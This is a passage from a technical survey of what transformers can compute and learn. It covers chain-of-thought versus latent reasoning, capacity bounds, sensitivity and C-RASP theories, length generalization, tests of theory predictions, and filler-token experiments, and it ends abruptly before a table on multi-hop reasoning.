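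Written steps keep some advantages over latent reasoning, one of which comes from randomness. A model usually samples each token from its predicted probabilities, so it can run algorithms that rely on random choices. Xu and Sato prove that this lets written chains estimate the number of solutions to some problems where counting them exactly is intractable, and sample from some distributions that latent reasoning can't reproduce. Their latent models are deterministic, however, so the advantage comes from the randomness rather than the text, and a latent model with a source of random numbers might have it too.

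Another advantage of reasoning in tokens is precision. Zou, Xiong and Liu (2026), in *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought*, report that latent reasoning scores 97.0% on ProsQA, a test that rewards exploring many paths, but only 34.1% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They attribute the gap to how firmly a model commits at each step. Choosing a token discards alternatives that a vector would keep, which hurts a search, but it also removes small errors that the vector would carry forward and that could then build up.

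Written steps are probably also easier to learn. Ordinary training compares a model's predictions with text, so it gives direct feedback on each written step but none on the loops in between. Zhou and Lu conjecture that this would make long hidden computations hard to learn.

### How much a finite model can hold

Depth is one finite resource, and the amount of information that a model's vectors can hold is another. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, prove a limit by counting. Suppose that a prompt consists of m vectors of d numbers, that every number lies between −r and r, and that the model cannot distinguish numbers closer together than ε. Then it can tell apart at most

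(1 + 2r/ε)^(dm)

prompts. If it always picks the most likely token, it has no more outputs than that. But with a vocabulary of V tokens there are V^n texts of length n, so most texts are out of reach once n is greater than

m × d ln(1 + 2r/ε) / ln V

For vectors of 2,048 16-bit numbers and a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, the limit is about 1,900 tokens of output for each prompt vector. Each extra token beyond the limit divides the reachable share of possible outputs by the vocabulary size.

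Meyer and colleagues tested the prediction on open models with 160 million to 3 billion parameters. They kept the weights fixed and searched for one to five prompt vectors that would make the model reproduce a given text exactly. The success rate stayed high up to a certain text length and then fell sharply. In their main example, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, that length grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of vectors, both for passages from books and for random tokens. The simplest form of the bound was 8 to 20 times the measured value, depending on the model. A refined form, which accounts for which vectors the models actually use, was 5 to 11 times the measured value.

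This is strong evidence that capacity grows linearly with the number of vectors. The remaining gap is harder to interpret, because failing to find a suitable prompt doesn't prove that none exists. The result also matters less for ordinary use, where prompts are made of tokens. There are only V^m prompts of m tokens, so any deterministic program, transformer or not, can produce at most V^m different outputs from them.

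The paper makes the bolder claim that a given transformer has a finite number of possible outputs, however long the prompt. This depends on the assumption that the model cannot distinguish two prompts, even very long ones, if they contain nearly the same mix of vectors. For vectors of 1,000 numbers, the resulting limit would be about 10³⁰⁰ tokens even if 1 + 4r/ε were only 2. Meyer and colleagues trained models to copy random strings of up to 50 tokens and found that accuracy collapsed on longer ones. A limit of 10³⁰⁰ tokens can't be the cause of failures just beyond the training lengths, which are a familiar problem of length generalization. Meyer and colleagues leave a proper test of the theorem to later work.

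Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) argue for a much lower ceiling in *The Deterministic Horizon*. They gave twelve models puzzles that involve rearranging up to 16 items into a given order through a series of swaps, and accuracy fell to 50% at solution lengths between 19 and 31. They attribute this to limits in the attention mechanism. But their theorem about attention allows a single layer to distinguish about 2^18,425 states, by their rough estimate for GPT-4o, and 16 items have only about 2^44 possible orders. They acknowledge that this bound has no effect on the puzzles.

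The horizon comes instead from a model of errors. For GPT-4o, Guo and colleagues set the chance of a mistake at step d to 0.02 + 0.001d, so the chance of a flawless solution falls to 95% after two or three steps and to 50% after 22. They fitted both constants to the accuracy curve that the formula is meant to explain. They suggest that the error rate rises because attention spreads more thinly as the text grows, but this accounts for about 11% of the increase.

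The evidence that architecture sets the horizon is also weak. The claim that the horizon depends on width is based on four open models, and a formula that uses the total number of parameters, N^0.16, fits them at least as well. Under that formula, the horizon would grow slowly but without limit, roughly doubling with a hundred times the parameters. Training on 5,000 worked solutions raised accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, but the researchers tried this on a single model with 8 billion parameters.

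Guo's doctoral thesis of the same name, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), goes further, claiming that no amount of training can move the ceiling. The proof relies on three modelling assumptions about how errors grow, and its tightest form also relies on an unproved hypothesis about how models store information. The thesis fits a different formula, 2.74 × ln L × √(ln D), where L is the number of layers and D is the width. This formula gives a horizon of about 27 steps for a Llama model with a width of 4,096. The conference paper measured 20 on its swap puzzles for a Llama model of the same width, but a limit set by architecture alone should not change with the task. The thesis also defines depth as the number of written steps times the number of layers. By that definition, a depth of 27 in a 32-layer model would be less than one step, so the measured horizons can't be the quantity in the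 theorem.

The formula also conflicts with results from small trained models. For a model with 24 layers and a width of 512, it gives a horizon of about 22 steps, but according to Merrill and Sabharwal's fit, models of that size can learn to follow roughly 300 rearrangements in a single pass.

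## What a model can express and what training finds

Merrill and Sabharwal's small transformers learned to follow hundreds of rearrangements in one pass, a task that is probably outside TC0. Yet similar models rarely learn parity (whether the number of 1s is odd), although parity is in TC0 and hand-built transformers can compute it. Recurrent networks learn parity easily and stay accurate on longer inputs, so the training data can't explain the transformers' difficulty either.

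### Sensitivity and sharp solutions

*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) traces the difficulty to how strongly the answer depends on single bits. A function's average sensitivity is the number of positions where flipping the bit changes the answer, averaged over all 2^n inputs of n bits.

For parity, the count is always n, because flipping any bit changes whether the total is odd or even. For majority, it depends on how evenly the bits are split. With three bits, no single flip changes the majority of 000 or 111. Each of the other six inputs has two bits that matter. In 110, for instance, flipping either 1 changes the majority, but flipping the 0 does not. The average is 12/8 = 1.5. A bit matters only if the others are tied, which becomes rarer as n grows. The average sensitivity of majority grows roughly as 0.8√n, so for 101 bits it is about 8, compared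 with 101 for parity.

A transformer has trouble making its answer depend on every bit of its input. If attention spreads evenly over 1,000 positions, flipping one bit changes the average by about 0.001. To reverse its answer in response, the model needs either very large weights or strong magnification from layer normalization, which divides by the spread of a vector's entries and so magnifies small differences when the entries are nearly equal. Hahn and Rofin prove that if the weights stay bounded, the average squared magnification for inputs of length n must grow at least about as fast as the average sensitivity divided by √n, ignoring logarithmic factors. This lower bound is roughly √n for parity and doesn't grow with n for majority.

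Such strong magnification works only if the entries almost exactly cancel. A small random change to the weights disturbs the cancellation, and most of the magnification disappears. To measure the effect, Hahn and Rofin define sharpness as the average squared change in the model's output when every weight shifts slightly in a random direction. If the correct outputs are +1 and −1, then for long inputs and very small shifts

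sharpness ≥ (average sensitivity)/n − (a term that shrinks exponentially with width)

For parity the right-hand side is close to 1, which is as large as the squared change when an output moves from +1 or −1 to 0, where it favours neither answer. For majority the bound goes to zero.

Even a tiny change to the weights makes a transformer that computes parity fail on long enough inputs. The settings that work are isolated points in weight space, and training, which moves in small steps, has to hit one almost exactly. A setting that is slightly off may still work on short inputs, which would explain why models that fit parity at one length fail at greater lengths.

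Hahn and Rofin tested this by training transformers on inputs of 4 to 30 bits, with a separate model for each length. Sharpness rose steadily with length for parity, but for majority it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose. In 39 successful runs on 25-bit parity, average sharpness jumped just as the loss fell to zero. These runs show that training can find parity solutions at modest lengths.

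The problem goes away if the model writes the running parity after each bit, because each new token then depends on only two symbols, the previous result and the next bit. With these written steps, sharpness stayed low even for inputs of about 300 bits.

The theorem concerns very long inputs and gives no length at which training must fail. It covers only encoders, and Hahn and Rofin leave open whether decoders face the same limits. It also describes the solutions rather than the path training takes towards them.

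### Programs made of running counts

Sensitivity gives each task one number. Another approach is to find a programming language whose short programs match what transformers learn. Yang and Chiang (2024) defined such a language, C-RASP, in *Counting Like Transformers*. Its basic operation counts the positions so far that meet some condition. Programs can add, subtract and compare counts, combine conditions with AND and NOT, and count the positions that meet a new condition.

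Their program for checking brackets has seven lines. The table shows its values at each position of the string "())(", which has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in an invalid order.

| Line of the program | ( | ) | ) | ( |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| opens = number of "(" so far | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| closes = number of ")" so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| violation = opens < closes | no | no | yes | no |
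| violations = number of positions so far with a violation | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| matched = (violations = 0) | yes | yes | no | no |
| balanced = (opens = closes) | no | yes | no | yes |
| valid = matched AND balanced | no | yes | no | no |

The result is the last value in the last row, so the program rejects the string.

Yang and Chiang prove that a transformer can carry out any C-RASP program on inputs of any length. An attention head that weights all positions equally computes each count divided by the number of positions. Two counts at the same position have the same divisor, so comparing these averages is equivalent to comparing the counts. The small network at each position performs the comparisons and the logical operations. Counting violations takes a second layer of attention because each violation depends on two counts.

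C-RASP has no operation for remainders, and no C-RASP program computes parity for inputs of every length. It also lacks attention that looks up a token by its content. Altabaa and colleagues prove that, without such attention, a C-RASP program for one lookup task must be exponentially long. Small transformers still learned the task and handled inputs longer than those in training.

### A guarantee for an idealized learner

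Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, connect C-RASP to learning. They imagine a learner that, for each n, looks at the transformers that can read n tokens and are correct on every input of length up to n/2. From these it picks one whose complexity is within 1/n of the lowest possible. The complexity measure adds up terms such as the number of layers and heads, the precision and the size of the weights. It also penalizes attention between distant tokens that depends only on their positions.

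If a C-RASP program solves the task, then once n is large enough, this learner always picks a transformer that is right on all inputs up to length n, twice the length it trained on. The program may also refer to nearby positions, such as the previous token, or to repeating patterns, such as every second token. The proof works because the limit on complexity leaves only finitely many distinct algorithms. Each wrong one makes a mistake at some length, so once the training inputs are long enough to reveal a mistake in every wrong algorithm, only correct ones remain.

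C-RASP programs exist for majority, bracket matching and copying a string in which no symbol repeats. None exists for parity, copying arbitrary strings, adding long numbers or reporting the most recent relevant symbol when irrelevant ones may follow it.

Huang and colleagues trained ordinary transformers on 8 algorithmic tasks and 17 regular languages, using inputs of up to 50 symbols, and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They had found programs for 13 of the languages and proved that none exists for the other four. The models generalized to the longer inputs only on the 13 languages with programs. The algorithmic tasks followed the same pattern. All 25 tasks are in TC0, so the circuit bound could not have separated the successes from the failures.

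The guarantee doesn't include the training length at which it takes effect. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves that no algorithm can calculate a sufficient length from the size of the program, even for programs with only two levels of counting. Such a program can encode an equation in whole numbers and accept only strings that represent a solution. Training data can distinguish it from a program that rejects everything only if the data contain an accepted string. But no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary equation of this kind has a solution, so none can calculate how long the training strings must be.

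These are worst cases, and training on 50 symbols was enough in the experiments. Yang and colleagues also prove that, for fixed-precision transformers, a training length exponential in the size of the program is enough.

Program size may explain why trained models fail on longer inputs in one task where the theory predicts success. The task is parity on inputs with at most 50 ones, which C-RASP can solve by listing the allowed counts (0, 2, 4 and so on up to 50). *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this list grows in proportion to the maximum number of ones, k, whereas checking for more than k ones takes a single comparison with a number about log k bits long. The paper proves that a number of training examples exponential in the program's size is enough. That number is exponential in k for limited parity but only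 a power of k for the comparison, which the paper's models learned almost perfectly. Both figures are upper limits on the examples needed, so they are consistent with the failure on parity but don't prove that it had to happen.

### Chains of thought with a fixed vocabulary

The proof that writing out intermediate steps extends what a transformer can compute from TC0 to P relies on weights set by hand. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* shows that, with a finite vocabulary and standard positional encodings, the only chains of thought that Huang and colleagues' learner can learn from short examples and continue correctly at greater lengths are those for problems in TC0.

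The proof treats the input as a message to the part of the model that writes the chain. A C-RASP program uses a fixed number of counts, say 20. Once the input ends, later tokens can use it only through the values of these counts at its last few positions. If only the final position matters, an input of length N allows at most (N + 1)^20 combinations of values, which is polynomial in N. A circuit can compute the counts at constant depth and look up the combination in a table of final answers. The length of the chain makes no difference, because the table skips it. (Someone must supply a table for each N, so this is TC0 without the uniformity condition.)

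If TC0 ≠ NC1 for non-uniform circuits, this learner can't acquire a chain of thought that follows the five cups at every length. The chain has to write down the new order after each rearrangement, so to write line 500, the model must find the 500th rearrangement in the prompt. The distance back to it changes with the length of the prompt, while the position rules that generalize cover only nearby tokens and repeating patterns. Searching by content doesn't work either, because the same rearrangement appears in many places. The learner has the same problem copying a long string with repetitions.

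The other obstacle is finding the latest value. Suppose a chain records the contents of a memory cell as 0, then 1, then 0, then 1, with other text in between. A search for that cell finds all four entries, but the model needs the last. Each value appears twice, so counting them doesn't identify the latest one.

For a problem outside TC0, the theorem implies that there is some way of increasing test length with training length that makes the learner fail again and again as both grow. The tests may have to be far longer than the training inputs, so the theorem does not show that the learner will fail at, for example, twice the training length.

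### Signposts and logged changes

Each obstacle has a remedy. For copying, the researchers put a unique marker, which they call a signpost token, after every input symbol. The string 1101 becomes

1 c₁ 1 c₂ 0 c₃ 1 c₄

and the model can find the third symbol by looking for c₃, wherever it is.

To find the latest value, the chain records changes instead of values. If a cell starts at 0 and its log reads 0→1, 1→0, 0→1, the model adds the starting value and the changes into each symbol, then subtracts the changes out of it:

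- For 0: 1 (start) + 1 (change in) − 2 (changes out) = 0
- For 1: 0 (start) + 2 (changes in) − 1 (change out) = 1

The current value is the one with a balance of 1. The order of the log entries doesn't matter, so counting is enough.

With both remedies, the learner can acquire a chain of thought for any computation that a Turing machine can perform. Each step of a one-tape machine takes four tokens: the machine's state, the marker for the current cell, a separator and the change. The guarantee comes from extending Huang and colleagues' theory to vocabularies that grow with the problem. The numbering starts at a random point in each training example so that training also covers markers with high numbers.

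The vocabulary has to grow. If the markers were spelled out in digits, the theorem would still apply, because digits are a finite vocabulary. For a model with a fixed context window, the researchers note that half as many markers as tokens would be enough. A window of a million tokens would then need 500,000 markers, several times the usual vocabulary of a language model.

### What the new formats achieved

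The researchers trained transformers with 25 million parameters on chains of thought in different formats. In the main experiments, the training problems had lengths of up to 30 and the test problems up to 60.

For parity, the usual chain gives the running result after every bit. The alternative starts with E for even and writes a new letter only when the result changes, so for the input 0010100 the two chains are

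- E E O O E E E
- E O E

The model can produce the second chain by alternating letters until it has written one more letter than there are 1s in the input, so it doesn't have to search for the next bit. With the same architecture and task, models trained on this format stayed accurate up to twice the training length, while those trained on the usual chain failed.

Signposts clearly improved accuracy at evaluating longer Boolean formulas. When the task was to track five objects through a series of swaps, models with signposts generalized to 1.7 times the training length, or about 50 swaps, and models that also logged changes generalized further. But when training went up to 50 swaps, only one run with the combined format generalized, and the researchers think their models needed more training. They also chose the best three runs for each format using tests that included longer problems, so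 a typical run would probably do worse.

Some of the benefit carried over to existing language models. Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Small 24B and Qwen2.5 7B, all much weaker than current systems, generally did better on formulas and swaps when worked examples in the prompt used ordinary numbers as signposts. The advantage grew as length increased from 10 to 30. In a separate test, the models had to give the final values of variables in a short program without writing any reasoning. They did much better when comments in the code recorded each change, such as "node_b: 1 -> 0".

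These prompts may help for other reasons too. In the formula task, each operator comes with the numbers of the parts it applies to, so whoever prepares the prompt has already worked out the formula's structure. In the code task, the comments repeat each new value next to the line that sets it.

### From the idealized learner to real training

*On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization* (Wei, 2026) uses the finite-vocabulary theorem to derive a general limit on language models. Wei defines structural generalization as correctly applying a finite set of rules to expressions nested to any depth. English sentences built from "both … and", "either … or" and "it is not the case that" can express any Boolean formula, so working out whether they are true is NC1-complete. Wei concludes that if TC0 ≠ NC1, transformers cannot learn structural generalization, even with a chain of thought.

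This follows only if nesting depth has no limit. Wei cites research that nesting in natural language rarely goes beyond five levels, and the benchmarks stop at twelve. A sentence built from these phrases with at most twelve levels has bounded length, so a constant-depth circuit can evaluate all such sentences. Wei reports that transformers score 40.6% on tests of unfamiliar structures, against 70.8% for systems with built-in grammatical knowledge. The theorem can't explain that gap, because it doesn't apply at these depths. Wei answers that a cut-off at twelve is arbitrary and that the benchmarks are meant to test mastery of the rule. That is a reasonable argument about what linguists want to measure, but it doesn't help predict what a model will get wrong.

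The learner also works differently from real training. It sees every input up to a given length and, among the programs that fit them all perfectly, chooses one by a complexity measure that no developer uses. Yang and colleagues argue that a task that is hard to learn under such favourable conditions should be harder still for ordinary training on limited data. This argument is persuasive about how much data a learner needs to rule out every wrong program, but less so about any one task, since real training may favour the right program for reasons the complexity measure leaves out.

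Three common practices weaken the link further. In reinforcement learning, developers reward correct answers, and the model can develop its own way of writing the steps. It might find something like the shorter parity chain without seeing an example. The theorem for the five cups would still apply, because it covers every format in a finite vocabulary. Developers can also add longer or more varied problems to the training data, so that the model practises on the lengths that matter. And if the model can run code, it can write a short program that loops over the input. The program stays the same length however many rearrangements there are, and the theorem doesn't cover the computer that executes it.

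A different positional encoding may also be enough. In earlier work, Hongjian Jiang and colleagues added custom relative encodings and obtained chains of thought that generalize in length and can simulate any computation. No one had yet used these encodings to train a language model.

### Success, failure and the levers that change them

A proof that suitable weights exist is weak evidence that a trained model will succeed. A forecaster who predicted success on all 25 of Huang and colleagues' tasks because they are in TC0 would have been wrong about parity, copying with repeats and several simple languages. Altabaa and colleagues likewise find that theories are right more often when they predict that a task is hard than when they predict that it is easy.

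Larger models don't necessarily close the gap. Yang and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters learned to add 15-digit numbers but could not add 20-digit ones. The length of the training examples made the difference, since models could handle 60 digits after training on 30-digit numbers.

A predicted failure of learning is also less durable than a limit on expressivity, which holds for every training method. The failure on parity disappeared for inputs up to twice the training length once the researchers changed what the model wrote between the question and the answer. Anyone who forecasts that such a failure will last is partly predicting that developers won't notice it or won't think it worth fixing with new data, a new format or a tool. If the task has commercial value, they probably will notice it and think it worth fixing.

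## How the theories' predictions have done in tests

Theories of what transformers can do often disagree about simple tasks, so testing trained models on these tasks can show which theory predicts best. Altabaa and colleagues compared seven theories on 19 tasks in October 2026. Where the literature didn't settle what a theory predicts for a task, they often had to prove it themselves.

### Seven theories and three tests

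The TC0 and AC0 theories rate a task as easy if it belongs to the class and as hard if it doesn't. C-RASP rates it as easy if a program made of running counts can solve it, and sensitivity theory rates it as hard if the answer depends on a large share of the individual bits. The comparison also includes three other theories:

- Star-free theory assumes that each attention head copies one earlier position. Such a model can tell in which order things happened, but it can't count in cycles, for example to tell odd from even.
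- MPC (massively parallel computation) treats the positions as machines with small memories that exchange messages for a fixed number of rounds. Between rounds, each machine may compute as much as it likes.
- BAPO (bounded attention prefix oracles) limits how much information can pass from the earlier part of a text to the later part. Tomlinson and colleagues used it to work out how long a chain of thought must be.

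The tasks are small and have exact answers. In some, the model has to decide whether all the bits in a string are 1, whether at least half are, or whether the number of 1s is odd. In others, it has to look up the symbol at a given position, add two binary numbers, check nested brackets or find a route through a network. In the "hop" tasks, it has to find the most recent earlier occurrence of the current symbol and move to the symbol after it, up to three times in a row.

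Altabaa and colleagues first trained four-layer transformers on inputs of a single length, between 8 and 256, and tested them on new inputs of the same length. They then trained models on lengths up to 32 and tested them on lengths up to 256, trying 27 combinations of model size and positional encoding. Finally, they gave the tasks, with inputs of length up to 128, to five language models with reasoning switched off: GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

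A task counted as easy if at least one run or one language model reached 90% accuracy at the greatest length, with an adjustment for guessing on most tasks. The table shows how often each theory was right. The test on longer inputs excludes three lookup tasks, and two tasks with hidden rules don't suit a language model that sees only three examples.

| Theory | Tasks rated easy | Same length (19 tasks) | Longer inputs (16) | Language models (17) |
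|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-RASP | 7 | 16 | 13 | 12 |
| Star-free | 8 | 15 | 10 | 11 |
| AC0 | 13 | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| BAPO | 13 | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| TC0 | 17 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| MPC | 17 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Sensitivity | 8 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |

Sensitivity theory has its own totals because it covers only nine of the tasks.

### A forecaster who always says "hard"

Most of the tasks were hard, which favours theories that often predict failure. Always predicting failure, without using any theory, would have been right on 11 of 19 tasks at the same length, 10 of 16 on longer inputs and 15 of 17 with language models.

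On language models, the constant rule beats all seven theories. On longer inputs, C-RASP is the only theory covering every task that beats it, and star-free ties with it. TC0 and MPC do worse than the constant rule in all three tests. Sensitivity theory covers only a few tasks, and on those the constant rule would score 4 of 9, 2 of 6 and 6 of 7. Sensitivity theory was therefore informative about small trained models but not about language models.

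Splitting the predictions by type shows where C-RASP and TC0 differ.

| Prediction | Right at the same length | Right on longer inputs | Right on language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| TC0 says hard | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| TC0 says easy | 8 of 17 | 6 of 14 | 2 of 15 |
| C-RASP says hard | 10 of 12 | 8 of 9 | 11 of 12 |
| C-RASP says easy | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 1 of 5 |

At the same length, 8 of the 19 tasks (42%) were easy. Of the tasks predicted to be easy because they are in TC0, 47% were. Knowing that a task is in TC0 is therefore almost no help in predicting whether a small transformer will learn it, whereas knowing that a C-RASP program exists for the task helps a good deal, at least for models trained on that one task.

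TC0's poor score is not evidence against the theorem, because "easy" here only means that the theorem doesn't rule the task out. Its two "hard" predictions held in every test. But both were about finding routes, which every other theory that covers these tasks also predicts to be hard, so the results don't favor TC0 over the other theories. The five-cups task, which was not among the 19 tested, would have been a better test because TC0 predicts that it is hard (if TC0 ≠ NC1), while MPC and BAPO predict that it is easy.

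Small differences in the ranking mean little. The three hop tasks are variations on one idea, as are the four bracket tasks, so there are fewer than 19 independent trials. Some grades also depend on a single lucky run. For example, small transformers got credit for handling long strings of one type of bracket because one of five runs with one of the 27 configurations succeeded.

The training method also affects the scores. Small transformers failed to learn to tell whether a given link appears in a list of links. When Altabaa and colleagues put the question before the list and gave the model feedback on every link, it learned the task and could handle longer lists. Using that version of the task would raise TC0's scores to 11 and 9 and lower C-RASP's to 15 and 12.

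### Right predictions for the wrong reason

The star-free, AC0 and C-RASP theories all correctly predicted that transformers would fail at parity. But the transformers tested failed even on eight-bit strings, with accuracy on the training examples between 49.7% and 59.1% across five runs.

A theorem about unlimited lengths can't explain why the network did little better than a coin toss on strings of eight bits. There are only 256 such strings, so a table with 256 answers would have been enough. The network had roughly three million weights, and each run had 65,536 training examples, an average of 256 per string.

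Altabaa and colleagues think sensitivity theory comes closest to the real cause because it attributes the difficulty to finding the solution. But even that theory is about long inputs, and some of Hahn and Rofin's models learned parity on 25 bits, so the failure at eight bits probably also depends on the details of training.

Small transformers couldn't learn the two route problems even for networks with eight points, so here too the TC0 bound's correct prediction doesn't show that the bound caused the failure.

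The language models failed at different tasks from the small transformers. They could not reliably take a majority vote or look up a symbol by its position in long inputs, both of which a four-layer transformer can learn. But they could check whether a link was on a list, which the small models could not learn from final answers alone. Language models are transformers too, so the architecture can't be the reason they fail at majority votes. Altabaa and colleagues suggest that the way text is split into tokens, the training data and the training process all play a part, and none of the seven theories covers these factors.

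Some tasks also required long answers. In the bracket task, a language model had to list every symbol that could legally come next at each point in the string. A string with 128 pairs of brackets required 257 lists, and a mistake in any of them counted as failure. A model also writes such an answer over many forward passes, so this is not a clean test of theories about a single pass.

### The same tasks with reasoning on

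When Altabaa and colleagues let GPT-5 reason at medium effort on the same prompts, it solved most versions of the tasks up to length 128. The exceptions were the bracket tasks, binary addition, and checking whether three given positions in a string all contain a 1. Altabaa and colleagues attribute the bracket failures to the answer format. On binary addition, the model ran out of tokens on 3% to 25% of the problems, depending on how the numbers were written, but excluding them would not change any grade.

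All the exceptions are tasks in TC0. None are route problems, which are probably outside it. This fits the theory of written steps. It also shows that knowing whether a task is in TC0 tells us little about how well a model will do on it when the model is allowed to reason before answering. GPT-5 made mistakes when adding two numbers, but it found routes in problems that a single pass probably can't solve at every length.

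### Where written steps help

Research on ordinary benchmarks had already suggested that written steps help with some kinds of question much more than others. Zayne Sprague and colleagues did a meta-analysis of more than 100 papers and ran their own experiments on 20 datasets with 14 models. They found that a chain of thought helps mainly with mathematics and symbolic reasoning, as Kurtulush (2026) recounts in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*. On MMLU, a set of exam questions from 57 subjects, 95% of the gain came from questions where the text or the model's response contained an equals sign.

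Kurtulush asked whether complexity classes could predict this pattern. Kurtulush assigned a class to each of five benchmarks and registered the hypotheses in advance, although some early results were already known. Three open models, with 7, 8 and 32 billion parameters, then answered each question twice, once directly and once with written steps. All three are far weaker than current systems.

| Benchmark | Assigned class | 32B model, direct | 32B model, with steps | Average gain, three models (points) |
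|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school word problems) | P-complete | 39.9% | 93.8% | 60.6 |
| MATH (competition problems) | P-complete | 31.9% | 87.3% | 60.5 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | L | 62.2% | 85.4% | 1.2 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | TC0 | 82.0% | 84.4% | 3.2 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | TC0 | 94.5% | 95.2% | 1.4 |

The large gains came where Kurtulush expected them, but the prediction that extra steps would hurt on TC0 tasks failed. An early draft had reported such harm only because the scoring program took the first capital letter from A to D as the answer, which was A whenever a model discussed the options in order. The HumanEval average combines very different results, since written steps raised the 32B model's score by 23 points and lowered the 7B model's by 29.

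Models might also answer familiar questions directly from memory. To check this for GSM8K, Kurtulush repeated the test with different names and numbers in the problems, and the gains from written steps stayed between 59 and 66 points. Kurtulush could not run the same check for MMLU and ARC. The models may have seen those questions in training, and their direct answers to ARC were already so good that written steps could add little.

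### Does a benchmark have a complexity class?

GSM8K is a finite list of questions, but complexity classes apply to infinite families of problems. Assigning GSM8K to a class therefore requires choosing which family the list comes from, and more than one choice is reasonable.

If GSM8K is treated as part of a family of word problems with any number of steps, that family may well be P-complete. But GSM8K problems take between two and eight steps, and if the family stops at eight, the arithmetic is in TC0, however large the numbers are. The same questions could therefore be classified either way, and the theory gives no way to tell which classification predicts how a model will do.

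The labels in the study were also hard to reproduce. Kurtulush had another language model label each question by the kind of computation it needs. Its labels matched the originals on 96% of the GSM8K questions it saw, but on only 4.3% for HumanEval and 1.5% for ARC. Overall agreement was 0.293 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, below the target of 0.7. The disagreement might not change ARC's class, since both labels belong to the same one, but the alternative label would change HumanEval's.

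Kurtulush uses Chen and colleagues' bound on chains of lookups only as motivation for the study. Even for the smallest of the three models, the bound would need a prompt of about 10^(10^34) tokens to apply.

The number of steps in each question gives better evidence than the classes do. On GSM8K, the 32B model's direct answers were right 54% of the time for problems with up to three calculations, 18% for four to six, and 7% for seven or more, though only 14 problems were that long. When the model wrote out its steps, it scored above 91% in all three groups. A forecaster can use a measurement like this without deciding what class GSM8K belongs to. The model had 64 layers, so problems with seven or eight steps were probably far from the limits of its architecture. The experiment can't separate the effect of writing results down from the effect of doing more computation.

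### Competition mathematics without written reasoning

Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, tested how well models solve math problems when they have to answer immediately. The test used 907 fairly easy competition problems, most of them from an American middle-school contest. One asks how many ways the police can handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs. In some runs, the prompt also included filler after the problem, such as the numbers from 1 to 300. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model at the time.

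| Prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| the problem alone | 45.2% |
| the problem, then counting to 300 | 51.0% |
| the problem stated five times | 51.2% |
| a promise of filler, but no filler | 45.8% |
| the problem alone, with up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning | 90.6% |

With filler, the model solved about 53 more problems, far too many to be chance. Counting, dots and meaningless Latin text worked about equally well. Telling the model to expect filler, without providing any, made almost no difference, so the model wasn't just responding to a hint that the problem needed care.

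Filler did not help GPT-4o or GPT-3.5. On a separate test of generated arithmetic problems, filler cut Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 53% to 32%, although repeating the problem raised it to 68%. In a test in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), filler made of animal or colour names reduced a model's accuracy at multiplication from about 91% to almost zero, partly because the model stopped giving short answers. When the prompt contained no worked examples, the model scored zero with or without filler.

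The ability to benefit from filler tokens without special training is new. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) recount that older commercial models gained nothing when researchers replaced their chain of thought with dots. Small transformers could learn to use filler, but only with training designed for it. Brauer and colleagues found that two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, benefit from filler without that training. On systems of equations, filler made of counting or dots raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi's from 18% to 36%. London and Kanade's remark that models need special training to benefit from padding therefore no longer holds.

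### Filler compared with the padding theorems

According to the padding theorems, filler tokens let a transformer do more work in parallel but don't let it solve problems outside TC0. Repeating the problem has the same limit, because a simple circuit could copy the text. Repetition may still help in practice. A language model processes text from left to right, so it can use the last sentence to interpret the first only when the first appears again.

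To see what a model does during the filler, Brauer and colleagues translated its internal vectors into the tokens they most resemble. When a question asked for the sum of two atomic numbers, the first number appeared early in the filler, the second later, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When DeepSeek got such a question wrong, usually both numbers appeared but the sum did not.

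In tests on systems of equations without filler, the intermediate results appeared in order from lower to higher layers, all at the position of the answer. With filler, they appeared in the same order of layers but were spread over many positions. With written steps, each result appeared just before the model wrote it down. Filler thus seems to spread the work of an ordinary forward pass across positions, as the theorems suggest it would.

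Brauer and colleagues also checked that the model uses the vectors it stores at the filler positions. They copied these vectors from one question into a similar one with a different answer. When the model then answered the second question, the first question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place in its ranking of possible next tokens. The model gave that answer in 13% of cases.

The theorems fit this picture, but they did not predict the size of the effect. Even n² padding tokens would mean 3,600 for a 60-token problem, whereas in Greenblatt's test Opus 4.5 got most of its gain from counting to 30 and did slightly worse counting to 3,000 than to 300. The theory does not explain why the benefit levels off so early, or why filler helps Opus 4.5 but not GPT-4o. The gains also were not limited to problems that split neatly into parallel parts. Filler helped with mathematics, which Greenblatt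 considers unusually serial, though Greenblatt notes that it may have helped only with the arithmetic.

### Longer chains of facts in one pass

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in 2026, can do much more without written reasoning than the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani (2026) wrote 24 puzzles that require several facts or operations in a row and told both models to answer immediately. In one group of puzzles, the model has to identify the inventor a city's airport is named after, count the letters in the surname, and name the element with that atomic number. The table shows how accuracy changed as Subramani made the city harder to identify.

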